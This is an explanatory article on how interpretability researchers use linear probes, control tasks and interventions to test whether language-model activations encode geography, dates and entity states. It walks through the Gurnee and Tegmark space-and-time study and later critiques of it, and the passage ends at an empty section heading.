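# Scoring language-model representations against known geography, dates, colors, layouts and entity states

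## What can a language model's representations be checked against?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. To do so, it turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called its internal representations. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know what information these lists contain. One way to find out is to test how well the lists predict a quantity that people have established independently of the model, such as a city's latitude. This quantity is called the reference, or ground truth. Only a few of the domains people write about have such a reference.

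### From planets to boxes

The clearest case comes from physics. The state of a planet orbiting the sun consists of the two bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and it determines where the planet goes next. The force between the bodies follows Newton's law, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. Anyone who trains a network on orbits can therefore compare the network's internal variables with the true state, and the law it seems to follow with Newton's law.

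In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the equation that best fitted its outputs. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different equation, and none of the equations made physical sense.

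In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simpler, single-planet orbits. They measured how well the networks' internal numbers predicted physical quantities, using R², which is 1 when predictions are perfect. For a network that saw only the last two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the gravitational force. For a network that saw the last hundred positions, it was only about 0.9 for the force but 0.998 for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse. The first network had something like Newton's account of the orbit, and the second had something closer to Kepler's, which fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve. Because Liu and colleagues had exact values for both the force and the ellipse, they could tell that the second network's 0.9, which would count as success in many fields, was not evidence for Newton's account.

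A language model computes internal numbers for the sentence "Justice sometimes asks more of us than friendship does" as readily as for any other, but no instrument measures the amount of justice in it, and no law gives the value after the next sentence. A researcher can ask people for ratings instead. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, allow for this in their definition of a "world model": where the world has no known mathematical form, human judgments can stand in for it, as when people label the sentiment of a product review. They concede that many such terms are hard to formalize. If a model's representation differs from the ratings, the raters may be wrong, a problem that hardly arises with latitude.

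A language model's representations can be checked against known facts in several domains. Places have latitudes and longitudes. Events have dates, such as the year in which a person died or a song came out. Colors have positions in measured color spaces such as CIELAB, a three-dimensional space built so that distance roughly matches the difference people see. A description of a layout, such as a room with the desk north of the door and the lamp east of the desk, fixes the arrangement at least in part. A text can also describe changes to an entity's state, meaning the current properties or location of something it mentions. For example, if an apple starts in Box A and someone moves it to Box B, the apple is now in Box B.

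### A value, a geometry, or a state with a rule

The kind of reference determines what a researcher can check. Latitude is a single numerical value for each city, so a researcher can measure how many degrees a prediction is off.

Colors can be compared by their distances from one another. Red is closer to orange than to blue, for example, and rotating the whole color space doesn't change these distances. A researcher can therefore check whether the same pairs of colors are close in the model and in the reference, without fitting a mapping between the two. Places can be compared in the same way. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) chose geography for this reason. Earlier tests had mostly asked about isolated facts, such as whether a given person is a writer, whereas a map constrains every city relative to all the others.

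The boxes have a state and an update rule, which determines the new state from the old one and the latest event. Vafa and colleagues used a very small world in which an agent stands on a line of numbered positions and starts at 1. The symbol R moves it up by one, L moves it down by one, and a third symbol leaves it in place. After R, R, L, it stands at position 2. Every step has one correct state, so a researcher can trace an error to the move where it first appears. The internal check matters because a network can produce good outputs while representing the state poorly. On a line of five positions, the networks' top prediction was always a legal move. But when Vafa and colleagues trained them on new tasks, the networks tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal from both.

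### Reading a number out of a model

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a starting vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each token's vector information from other tokens and the result of a further calculation on the token's own vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector after any layer as a running total of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

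Researchers have to choose which activations to treat as a model's representation of Rome. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used the activation at the last token of each name, in models whose activations had between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. Liétard and colleagues put names into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged over the last four layers.

A linear probe turns an activation into a prediction by a weighted sum. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results, and treats the total as, say, a latitude. The researcher finds the weights from labeled examples. With thousands of weights to set, a probe can easily fit the accidents of those examples, and ridge regression guards against this by penalizing large weights. Stack the activations of the cities as rows of a matrix A and their known coordinates as rows of a matrix Y. Ridge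 regression then chooses the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the solution is

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term of the minimized sum is the squared prediction error. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. I is the identity matrix. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out one training example at a time and checking how well a fit to the rest predicted it.

As a toy example, suppose the activations contained a single number, which is 2 for Oslo, 1 for Madrid, −1 for Cairo and −2 for Caracas. The cities' rounded latitudes are 60, 40, 30 and 10 degrees north. Their mean is 35, so the deviations are 25, 5, −5 and −25 degrees. With one number per city, the formula for the weight reduces to a fraction. The numerator is the sum of each activation times its deviation, which is 110. The denominator is the sum of the squared activations, which is 10, plus λ. With λ =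 1 the weight is 10, so the probe predicts a latitude of 35 + 10 × activation. Without the penalty the weight would be 11.

A probe tends to look good on the cities that shaped it, so the score has to come from others. Liétard and colleagues fitted their probes on a random 80% of the data and scored them on the remaining 20%. Here are three test cities for the toy probe, again with invented activations:

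| Test city | Activation | Predicted latitude | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | 1.1 | 46 | 50 |
| New Orleans | 0.3 | 38 | 30 |
| San José, Costa Rica | −2.1 | 14 | 10 |

The squared errors are 16, 64 and 16, which sum to 96. Guessing the mean of the three true latitudes, 30, for every city would give a sum of 800. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the two sums, or 1 − 96/800 = 0.88. It is 0 for a probe that is only as accurate as guessing the mean, and it can be arbitrarily negative on test data. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, and it is 1 here because the probe puts the three cities in the right order. A probe that placed each city exactly 40 degrees too far north would still have a rank correlation of 1, but its R² would be −5.

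### Control tasks

A high score may still reflect the probe's own ability to learn rather than anything in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that is still used. They fitted probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred, and fitted the probes again. A probe can score well on this control task only by memorizing the part of speech assigned to each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

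Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The neural probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real labels, but it learned the random labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a large part of the argument for keeping probes linear.

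For numerical references, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels. Liétard and colleagues randomly assigned the coordinates to the wrong cities ten times, and reported how much lower the real probe's error was, as a share of the error with shuffled coordinates. In the toy case, suppose Oslo is given a latitude of 40, Madrid 30, Cairo 10 and Caracas 60. The weight falls from 10 to about −1.8, and the predictions for all three test cities are between 33 and 39 degrees.

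The way to shuffle labels depends on the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early steps work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes still beat this stricter control. For probes that predict where cities are, the obvious shortcut is to identify the country, and researchers can test for this by leaving whole countries out when fitting the probe.

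### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe that passes these checks shows that the information can be decoded from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that does not mean the pond represents the word.

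An experiment supports this caution. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, and guessing would give 50%.

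A probe may also detect the wrong property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of an early Llama model. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. They had probably found a property that merely correlated with truth in the original statements. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

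To test whether a model uses a supposed representation, researchers intervene by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on Amazon reviews in which a single internal unit tracked sentiment. Researchers could make the network write negative or positive text by holding that unit at different values. Removing information is a less decisive test. Barez and colleagues caution that if the output stays the same, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

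### Static word embeddings

Ravichander and colleagues also found that much of the useless tense information came from the word vectors they had started their networks with. When they started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on the same type of network, now trained on the full ordinary data, was 61% rather than 82%.

Those ready-made vectors were static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. An algorithm such as Word2Vec or GloVe learns the vector from the words that occur near that word in a large body of text. "Bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution, whereas a language model's activation for the word changes with the sentence. Static embeddings contain structure, such as a fairly consistent direction from countries to their capitals. Li and colleagues point out that even co-occurrence statistics, which count how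 often words appear near each other, contain a rough linear version of such relations. They therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the network's input would produce it. By that standard, someone who finds a map of the world in a model's activations still has to show that the word counts did not already contain it.

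## How accurately can places and dates be read from a model?

Gurnee and Tegmark made the best-known attempt to read a map of the world out of a language model, in a study that appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Liétard and colleagues had earlier found only limited geographic information in models with up to 345 million parameters (the numbers set during training). Gurnee and Tegmark tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on tens of thousands of names, and covered dates as well as places.

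### Six lists of names

Their world list comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and contains towns, natural features such as lakes, and structures such as churches. They dropped every entry whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, since a model may never have learned about such places. A second list covers the United States, down to counties, colleges and zip codes. A third covers New York City, with the schools, bridges and housing projects that the city government tracks. The other three lists give the year of death for historical figures, the release date for songs, films and books, and the publication date for *New York Times* headlines.

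The researchers ran each name through the three sizes of Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and through six smaller Pythia models. They fitted a separate ridge regression probe to the last-token activations at each layer. They put all works by the same creator in either the training set or the test set, because a probe could otherwise use the singer to date a song.

In all six datasets, R² rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Larger models also had higher R². Llama-2 scored much higher than Pythia, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because it was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia.

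The table gives R² on the test names for linear probes at 60% of each model's depth. The last column comes from *How High Is 0.6?*, a later paper by Garg (2026), who fitted predictors to the same names without a language model, using only counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name.

| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
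| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

An R² of 0.911 is high, but a good part of it comes from information in the names themselves. About a quarter of the world places originally had a state or province at the end of the name, as in "Dallas County, Iowa." Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not be applied to the name of the state, but the state is still in the text. Names also give clues to dates, since anyone can guess from the name that Blanche of Castile was not a twentieth-century figure.

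Garg therefore asks how much of the remaining gap a probe closes. For world places and Llama-2-70B, it closes (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%. The share is 86% for songs, films and books, 58% for historical figures and 54% for headlines. These substantial shares show that the activations contain information about places and dates that the letters don't.

For New York, however, the largest model closes 4% of the gap, which is within the margin of error, and the smallest scores below the spelling predictor. Gurnee and Tegmark had noticed that the largest model gained most over the others on New York, and suggested that still larger models might form detailed maps of single cities. Garg points out that a larger model could just as well be making better use of the borough names and numbers in the strings.

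A more flexible probe barely improves on a weighted sum. Gurnee and Tegmark replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network with 256 hidden units, and R² did not rise by more than 0.02 for any Llama-2 model on any dataset. For Llama-2-7B on headlines, it fell by almost 0.1.

The two researchers also varied how the names were presented. Putting a request for a place's latitude and longitude before its name, or a statement that it is in New York, made little or no difference to Llama-2-70B's scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores a good deal, which surprised the researchers, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less. For headlines, probing a period added at the end gave clearly better scores than probing the last word. Llama-2 seems to compute a rough position or date for a name whether or not it is prompted to, though unrelated text nearby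 can disturb the result.

### Proximity error

R² measures accuracy across a whole dataset. For a single place, the natural measure is the distance between its predicted and true locations, but Gurnee and Tegmark argue that measuring this error in kilometers is misleading. A 500 km error on the East Coast of the United States moves a city past several others, while the same error in Siberia may move a town past almost no other places.

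The proximity error for a place is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Suppose a probe's prediction for Philadelphia is 500 km off, and its predictions for 150 of 1,000 other places are closer than that to the real Philadelphia. The proximity error is then 0.15. If the prediction for a Siberian town is also 500 km off, but only two other places are predicted closer to the town's true position, the proximity error is 0.002. Perfect predictions give 0 and random ones average 0.5. The measure also works for dates, with years in place of kilometers.

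The drawback is that the error depends on what else is on the list. If the world list had more Siberian towns, a 500 km miss there would count as a larger error. Errors for the world and for New York are also effectively in different units, since each measures a place against its neighbors on the same list.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B and came within 0.01 of the published R² for both world places and historical figures. For places, an R² of 0.88 corresponded to a median error of about 760 km, roughly the distance from Berlin to Zagreb. For historical figures, an R² of 0.78 corresponded to a median error of between 84 and 95 years in the year of death, depending on which figures were included.

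### A map, or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the most serious objection to their own result, which is that a probe could predict latitude from features that don't represent where countries are. A model surely somehow represents that Milan is in Italy. Suppose it has a separate feature for each country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. Nothing in these features puts Italy closer to Norway than to Kenya. But a probe can add them up, weighting each by its country's average latitude, and the total will be a good estimate of any place's latitude.

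Take three countries, and suppose that the training cities average 63 degrees north in Norway, 42 degrees north in Italy and 2 degrees south in Kenya. The probe uses these averages as its weights. Here are its predictions for six test cities, with southern latitudes as negative numbers:

| Test city | Predicted latitude | True latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | 63 | 70 |
| Kristiansand | 63 | 58 |
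| Milan | 42 | 45 |
| Palermo | 42 | 38 |
| Kisumu | −2 | 0 |
| Mombasa | −2 | −4 |

The squared errors add up to 107, against about 4,608 for guessing the mean every time, so R² is 0.98 even though the probe puts Milan at the same latitude as Palermo. In this example, the map is in the probe's weights, learned from the researcher's labels, and not in the model.

The same is true of the real data. For each test place in the world list, Barenholtz predicted the average coordinates of the training places in the same country. That gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any probe in the original study. Predicting each historical figure's death year from the century alone gave an R² that rounds to 1.00. Country labels alone could therefore produce a score of 0.911 or higher.

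Gurnee and Tegmark ran held-out group tests to separate the two explanations. In the toy example, this means fitting the probe without any Kenyan cities. The "in Kenya" feature is then 0 for every training city, so the fit gives it no weight, and the probe places Mombasa at the average latitude of the Norwegian and Italian cities, about 52 degrees north. If the model represented latitude itself, a probe fitted on Norway and Italy would have some chance of getting Kenya right.

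They left out one group at a time and averaged the proximity errors over all groups. The table has the results for Llama-2-70B.

| Dataset | Group left out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
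| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubles but stays well below the 0.5 that random guessing would give. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, however. On an evenly filled round map, a probe that put every place from the missing group at the exact center would have an average error of about 0.29, provided the other places landed where they belong. The errors for world and US places are still below 0.29, so the activations contain some information about roughly where the missing countries and states are. The error for New York is above 0.29, and the probes barely generalize from four boroughs to the fifth.

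Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probes placed the missing countries. The probes tended to put them in the right direction relative to everything else but at the wrong absolute position. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe picks up, but that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees country by country. They call this weak evidence and concede that broader features could produce the same pattern. For example, if Kenya were missing, a feature for "in Africa" would shift its predicted position toward Africa without any finer map.

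A harder test by Barenholtz supports that caution. When whole continents were left out instead of single countries, R² was negative for both language models in the study, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the mean. The conversion problem may again be part of the reason, since a map with the right directions but the wrong position also gets a lower R².

Dates are less affected, at least in the original test, where leaving out a century raises the error from 0.115 to 0.119. But most of the missing centuries have neighbors on both sides, and eighteenth-century names have much in common with seventeenth- and nineteenth-century ones. When Barenholtz divided the figures by death year into five blocks of equal size and left out each in turn, R² for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.78 to 0.19.

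Barenholtz tested more directly for a map within countries by subtracting each country's average from both the predicted and true coordinates, then correlating the remainders. For Llama-2-7B the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, so the probe only weakly distinguishes northern Italian cities from southern ones. Within centuries the correlation was at most 0.12. Barenholtz then removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country label, and fitted new probes to what was left. Their overall R² was practically zero, but their correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Country membership therefore accounts for nearly all of the original probe's score, but the activations also contain information about location within countries. Static word embeddings contain some geographic information too, with an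 R² of about 0.5 to 0.6 on the same places.

Gurnee and Tegmark also checked whether a probe might be combining unrelated directions, such as one for the latitudes of cities and another for the latitudes of lakes. Leaving a whole type of place out of the probe's training data raised the average proximity error for Llama-2-70B only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the directions are largely shared. For songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, though the dates stayed mostly in the right order.

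They also restricted the probes to the few directions along which the activations vary most, which leaves far fewer weights to fit. As they added directions, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². As with the missing countries, the rough order is easy to recover, but the exact coordinates require many more weights.

### Does the model use the directions the probes find?

These results don't show that Llama-2 uses latitude when it writes about a place. To investigate this, Gurnee and Tegmark examined individual neurons. In a transformer, a neuron is a unit inside a layer that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and, depending on the result, adds a fixed vector back to the activation. A neuron's input weights, its output vector and a probe's weights all have the same number of entries as the activation, so the researchers could search for neurons whose weights point in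 nearly the same direction as a probe's.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports several individual neurons that track places or dates. Using the weights of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B as a probe gave results that had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The paper describes such neurons as very strong evidence because their weights come from training on text alone, with no coordinates or dates as targets. That is a fair point, although the search for these neurons used a probe fitted to labels and picked the best matches from an enormous number of neurons.

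In the direct test, the researchers gave the model the names of a famous work and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would be a digit for the decade. They then held the same neuron at a series of fixed values and recorded the model's probabilities for that digit. Changing this one neuron could change the predicted decade for all three works tested (a song, a film and a book). This is evidence that the neuron affects the output when the model is predicting a date, but it comes from three prompts and one neuron, at values the researchers chose.

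The deletion experiments are harder to interpret. The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero, ran the model on Wikipedia articles about places and works of art, and listed the ten contexts in which next-token prediction worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten contexts concerned climate, and in seven the next token was a code from the Köppen climate classification. In the worst case, the probability of the correct code fell to about an eighth of its former value. For the other space neuron, the next token was "Europe" or a part of Europe in seven of the ten contexts.

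Either a neuron that tracks latitude or one that tracks tropical climates would produce the first list. The date neuron from the earlier test did less well. Only two of its ten contexts involved a year, and most of the others were song and album titles. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report the average damage over all contexts or the same lists for randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to tell how unusual these lists are.

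They also did not try to change a model's representation of where a city is. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried this soon afterwards in *More than Correlation*, using GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of" and changed the city's activation in the twelfth layer, in 80 small steps, to move a probe's prediction closer to the city's true coordinates. The model's accuracy in naming the country rose by 0.18 percentage points. When they changed the activation in the opposite direction, accuracy fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

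Chen and colleagues explain the asymmetry by saying that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could add little. Another possible explanation is that moving away from the truth, unlike moving toward it, has no natural end point, so 80 steps may take the activation far outside the range the model normally produces, which could spoil almost any prediction. Random changes did not affect accuracy in a separate test, which counts against this second explanation, but the researchers report no such control for the next-word test.

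Their most specific result comes from that separate test, in which they trained a classifier to predict the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. They edited the activation for Tokyo so that the probe's prediction moved toward Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as one would expect if later layers use something like a position. But the shift was too small to change the classifier's answer, and they had added the classifier to the model.

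*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that changing a model's activations along the directions picked out by linear probes often has little effect on its output. Restricting the probes to directions that the output is sensitive to made the typical intervention 17% to 118% more effective, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy at detecting the concept by only 3%. The best direction for reading a latitude may therefore be a poor one for changing it, and a weak intervention doesn't prove that the model ignores latitude. On the evidence so far, Llama-2-7B has at least one neuron that can shift a date it writes, but it is still unknown whether any model relies on a map when it writes about places.

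### What the labels measure

The world list gives each entry one pair of coordinates, but many entries are areas rather than points. The Caspian Sea is more than 1,000 km long, and the Canary Islands are an archipelago, so a prediction can be hundreds of kilometers from the label and still be in the right place. The problem is milder for cities. *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle coordinates, also uses one reference point per city, and its limitations section notes that a model can lose all credit for naming an adjacent city when the point is near a boundary.

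Latitude and longitude are also awkward targets for a weighted sum. A place at 179 degrees east and another at 179 degrees west are two degrees apart on the globe, or about 220 km at the equator, but a probe that minimizes squared error treats them as 358 degrees apart. A degree of longitude also shrinks from about 111 km at the equator to half that at 60 degrees north. Chen and colleagues replaced the squared error with the distance over the surface of the globe:

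d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and r is the radius of the Earth. Probes fitted this way produced a more recognizable map, in which China and Japan no longer overlapped.

The choice of places also affects how accurate a probe appears. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their list, drawn from English Wikipedia, leans toward the English-speaking world and includes far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. A probe can score well on such a list by doing well on a few thoroughly documented countries, which could make models look more accurate than they are. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested newer models on reconstructing routes and found consistently worse results in the Global South, with gaps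 of up to 50% between Africa and North America for some models. The requirement of 5,000 page views adds to the bias, since it removes the places that models are least likely to have learned about.

Dates have a deeper problem, because no single year is the correct date for a person. Gurnee and Tegmark use the year of death. Mozart was still composing when he died in 1791, so most of what people write about him concerns the years just before that date. Einstein died in 1955, but his most famous papers date from 1905 and 1915. If the gap between best-known work and death were the same for everyone, the probe could add a constant. But the gap varies by decades, so a representation that correctly encoded when people were active would score worse against their years of death.

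This can't be the main source of error in the figures dataset, where median errors are 84 to 95 years. It could well contribute to the very weak ordering within centuries, where a few decades can change the order. The released data include birth years, so researchers could test whether the middle of a person's life is easier to predict than its end.

Each headline is labeled with its publication date. One example in the study is "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj." The words "socially distanced" indicate the year, and without them the headline would fit any year of the decade. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to keep only headlines about datable events by restricting the list to a few news desks and removing every headline with a question mark. One of the desks they kept was obituaries, where the event is a death but the headline often describes something the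 person did half a century earlier. The low score for headlines, 0.746 for the largest model, probably reflects such labels as much as any weakness in Llama-2.

### Order without a trained probe

Many of these worries arise because the probe has thousands of weights and can store a map of its own. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) use no probe in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They use output embeddings, the single vectors that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI return for a whole text, so they need no access to a model's layers.

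Their method starts from a few pairs of texts that are far apart on the scale of interest, such as an early and a late speech. For each pair they subtract one embedding from the other, and they add up the differences to get an axis:

d = Σ (p₁ − p₂)

They then score every other text by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and d. These scores give an order but not years or degrees. They compare this order with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order, and random scores give a τ of about 0.

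For US presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, with three pairs of speeches as seeds, τ was 0.79 for a Voyage AI model and 0.59 for OpenAI's ada-002, both of which predate 2025. Results for single parties ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, but each party gave only about sixteen speeches, so the differences mean little. The researchers also averaged the embeddings of each day's world news from May 2020 to October 2025. Randomly drawn seeds gave much better orders when sorted by date than when left in random sequence, which confirms that the seeds' dates matter.

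Feuerstein and colleagues' axis could order days that fell between its early and late seeds, but an axis built on one period failed to extend to later or earlier ones. They conclude that it reflects how topics drifted over those years more than time in general. For example, the axis may separate 2020 news from 2025 news only because much more of the 2020 news is about the pandemic. In preliminary tests, the order held when they masked years, events and people's names, but vocabulary can drift in many other ways.

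For geography, the researchers used the names of well-known places and a Google model, text-embedding-004, with two pairs of seeds per axis. The τ was 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude, so about 81% and 90% of pairs of places were in the right order. The method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York. The researchers suggest that its many replicas around the world, or the common words "statue" and "liberty," caused the error.

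These scores are lower than a probe's, but the country objection applies less to them, because an axis made from four places can't assign a separate weight to each country. If countries were unrelated features, all places outside the seeds' countries would score about the same, in no particular order. So the embeddings of different countries must already be arranged somewhat geographically, even if only because northern places share more vocabulary with other northern places.

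A second test is less convincing on this point. The researchers divided the most-viewed towns and cities from Gurnee and Tegmark's list into three stretches of longitude. The τ was 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.848 from Tokyo across the date line to Manhattan. But this time they embedded each name with its country, as in "Manhattan, United States," so putting the countries in the right order would be enough to produce much of these scores.

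### Newer models

Researchers have since fitted similar probes to the successors of Llama-2, which dates from 2023. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) predicted latitude and longitude from the activations of 17 open models in the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. R² was between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and close to zero when they shuffled the coordinates. They examined four supposed parallels between language models and brains, and only the geographic map appeared consistently in all 17 models.

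These scores are much lower than 0.911, but the probes also had far less training data, so the gap doesn't show that newer models have worse maps. Wu and colleagues used 45 cities and fit each probe's thousands of weights to 36 examples, while Gurnee and Tegmark had tens of thousands. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.56 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and Qwen3-0.6B, with less than a hundredth as many parameters, scored 0.53 and 0.67. With so few cities, the experiment could easily miss a real advantage for the larger model. It shows that some geographic information can be read linearly from many models, but not how detailed that information is. Wu and colleagues also didn't intervene on the map.

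Newer studies of dates mostly test how a model represents a year given in the text, rather than one it has to supply from training, such as the year Dante died. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) fits linear probes to years from 1990 to 2024, written in five languages and three date formats. *The Other Mind* (2025) gives models such as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B two years at a time and predicts how far apart they are by several measures.

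At the scale of a single city, newer models don't yet look better than Llama-2 did on New York. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models the coordinates of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London and asked for a description of each location. Before further training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B produced descriptions that matched the real ones less well than a random listing from the same city did, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better. The test is somewhat unfair, since the score rewards similar wording and a random listing already has the style of a listing. It also goes from coordinates to words, the reverse of a probe. After training on the listings, the models reproduced the descriptions of known locations far better, and the researchers found signs of spatial order in the activations. That order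 may come from the coordinates supplied in training, so it isn't evidence that the models had a map of Los Angeles beforehand.

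## Why do places and dates form maps, lines and circles?

Llama-2 learned from text alone, so any geography in its activations must come from text. Some of it could come from sentences that state where places are, and some from the simpler fact that people tend to mention nearby places together.

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested this idea on 50 large US cities. They took samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. They then used latent semantic analysis to compress these counts to 300 numbers per word. The method gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar paragraphs, even if the words never occur together. Finally, they used multidimensional scaling to map the cities on a plane so that cities with similar numbers were close together.

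The cities' positions along the map's two axes correlated with their true longitude and latitude, even though the procedure used no coordinates. The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.61 for longitude and from 0.32 to 0.44 for latitude, depending on the newspaper. These maps are crude, since even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only 37% of the variance. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a sheet of paper, the cities' average positions had correlations of about 0.8 on both axes.

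Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look similar only because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the test on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names appeared within five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude.

A map made this way has no fixed orientation. Rotating or flipping it leaves the distances between cities unchanged, so the method can't distinguish north from south or east from west, as Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, also note that this earlier work recovered relative positions, not absolute ones. To get latitude and longitude in degrees, someone has to supply the coordinates of some of the cities, as researchers do when they fit a probe.

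Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, tried the same approach on Middle-earth. The co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude on Middle-earth's map. Because the place is fictional, the pattern must come from how Tolkien arranged the story. The researchers also asked people to locate the cities after either reading the books or memorizing a map. Both groups gave similar answers, but the co-occurrences predicted the readers' answers better than the map group's. Readers may therefore pick up some geography from which names appear together, although they also read explicit descriptions of the journeys.

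### From word counts to waves

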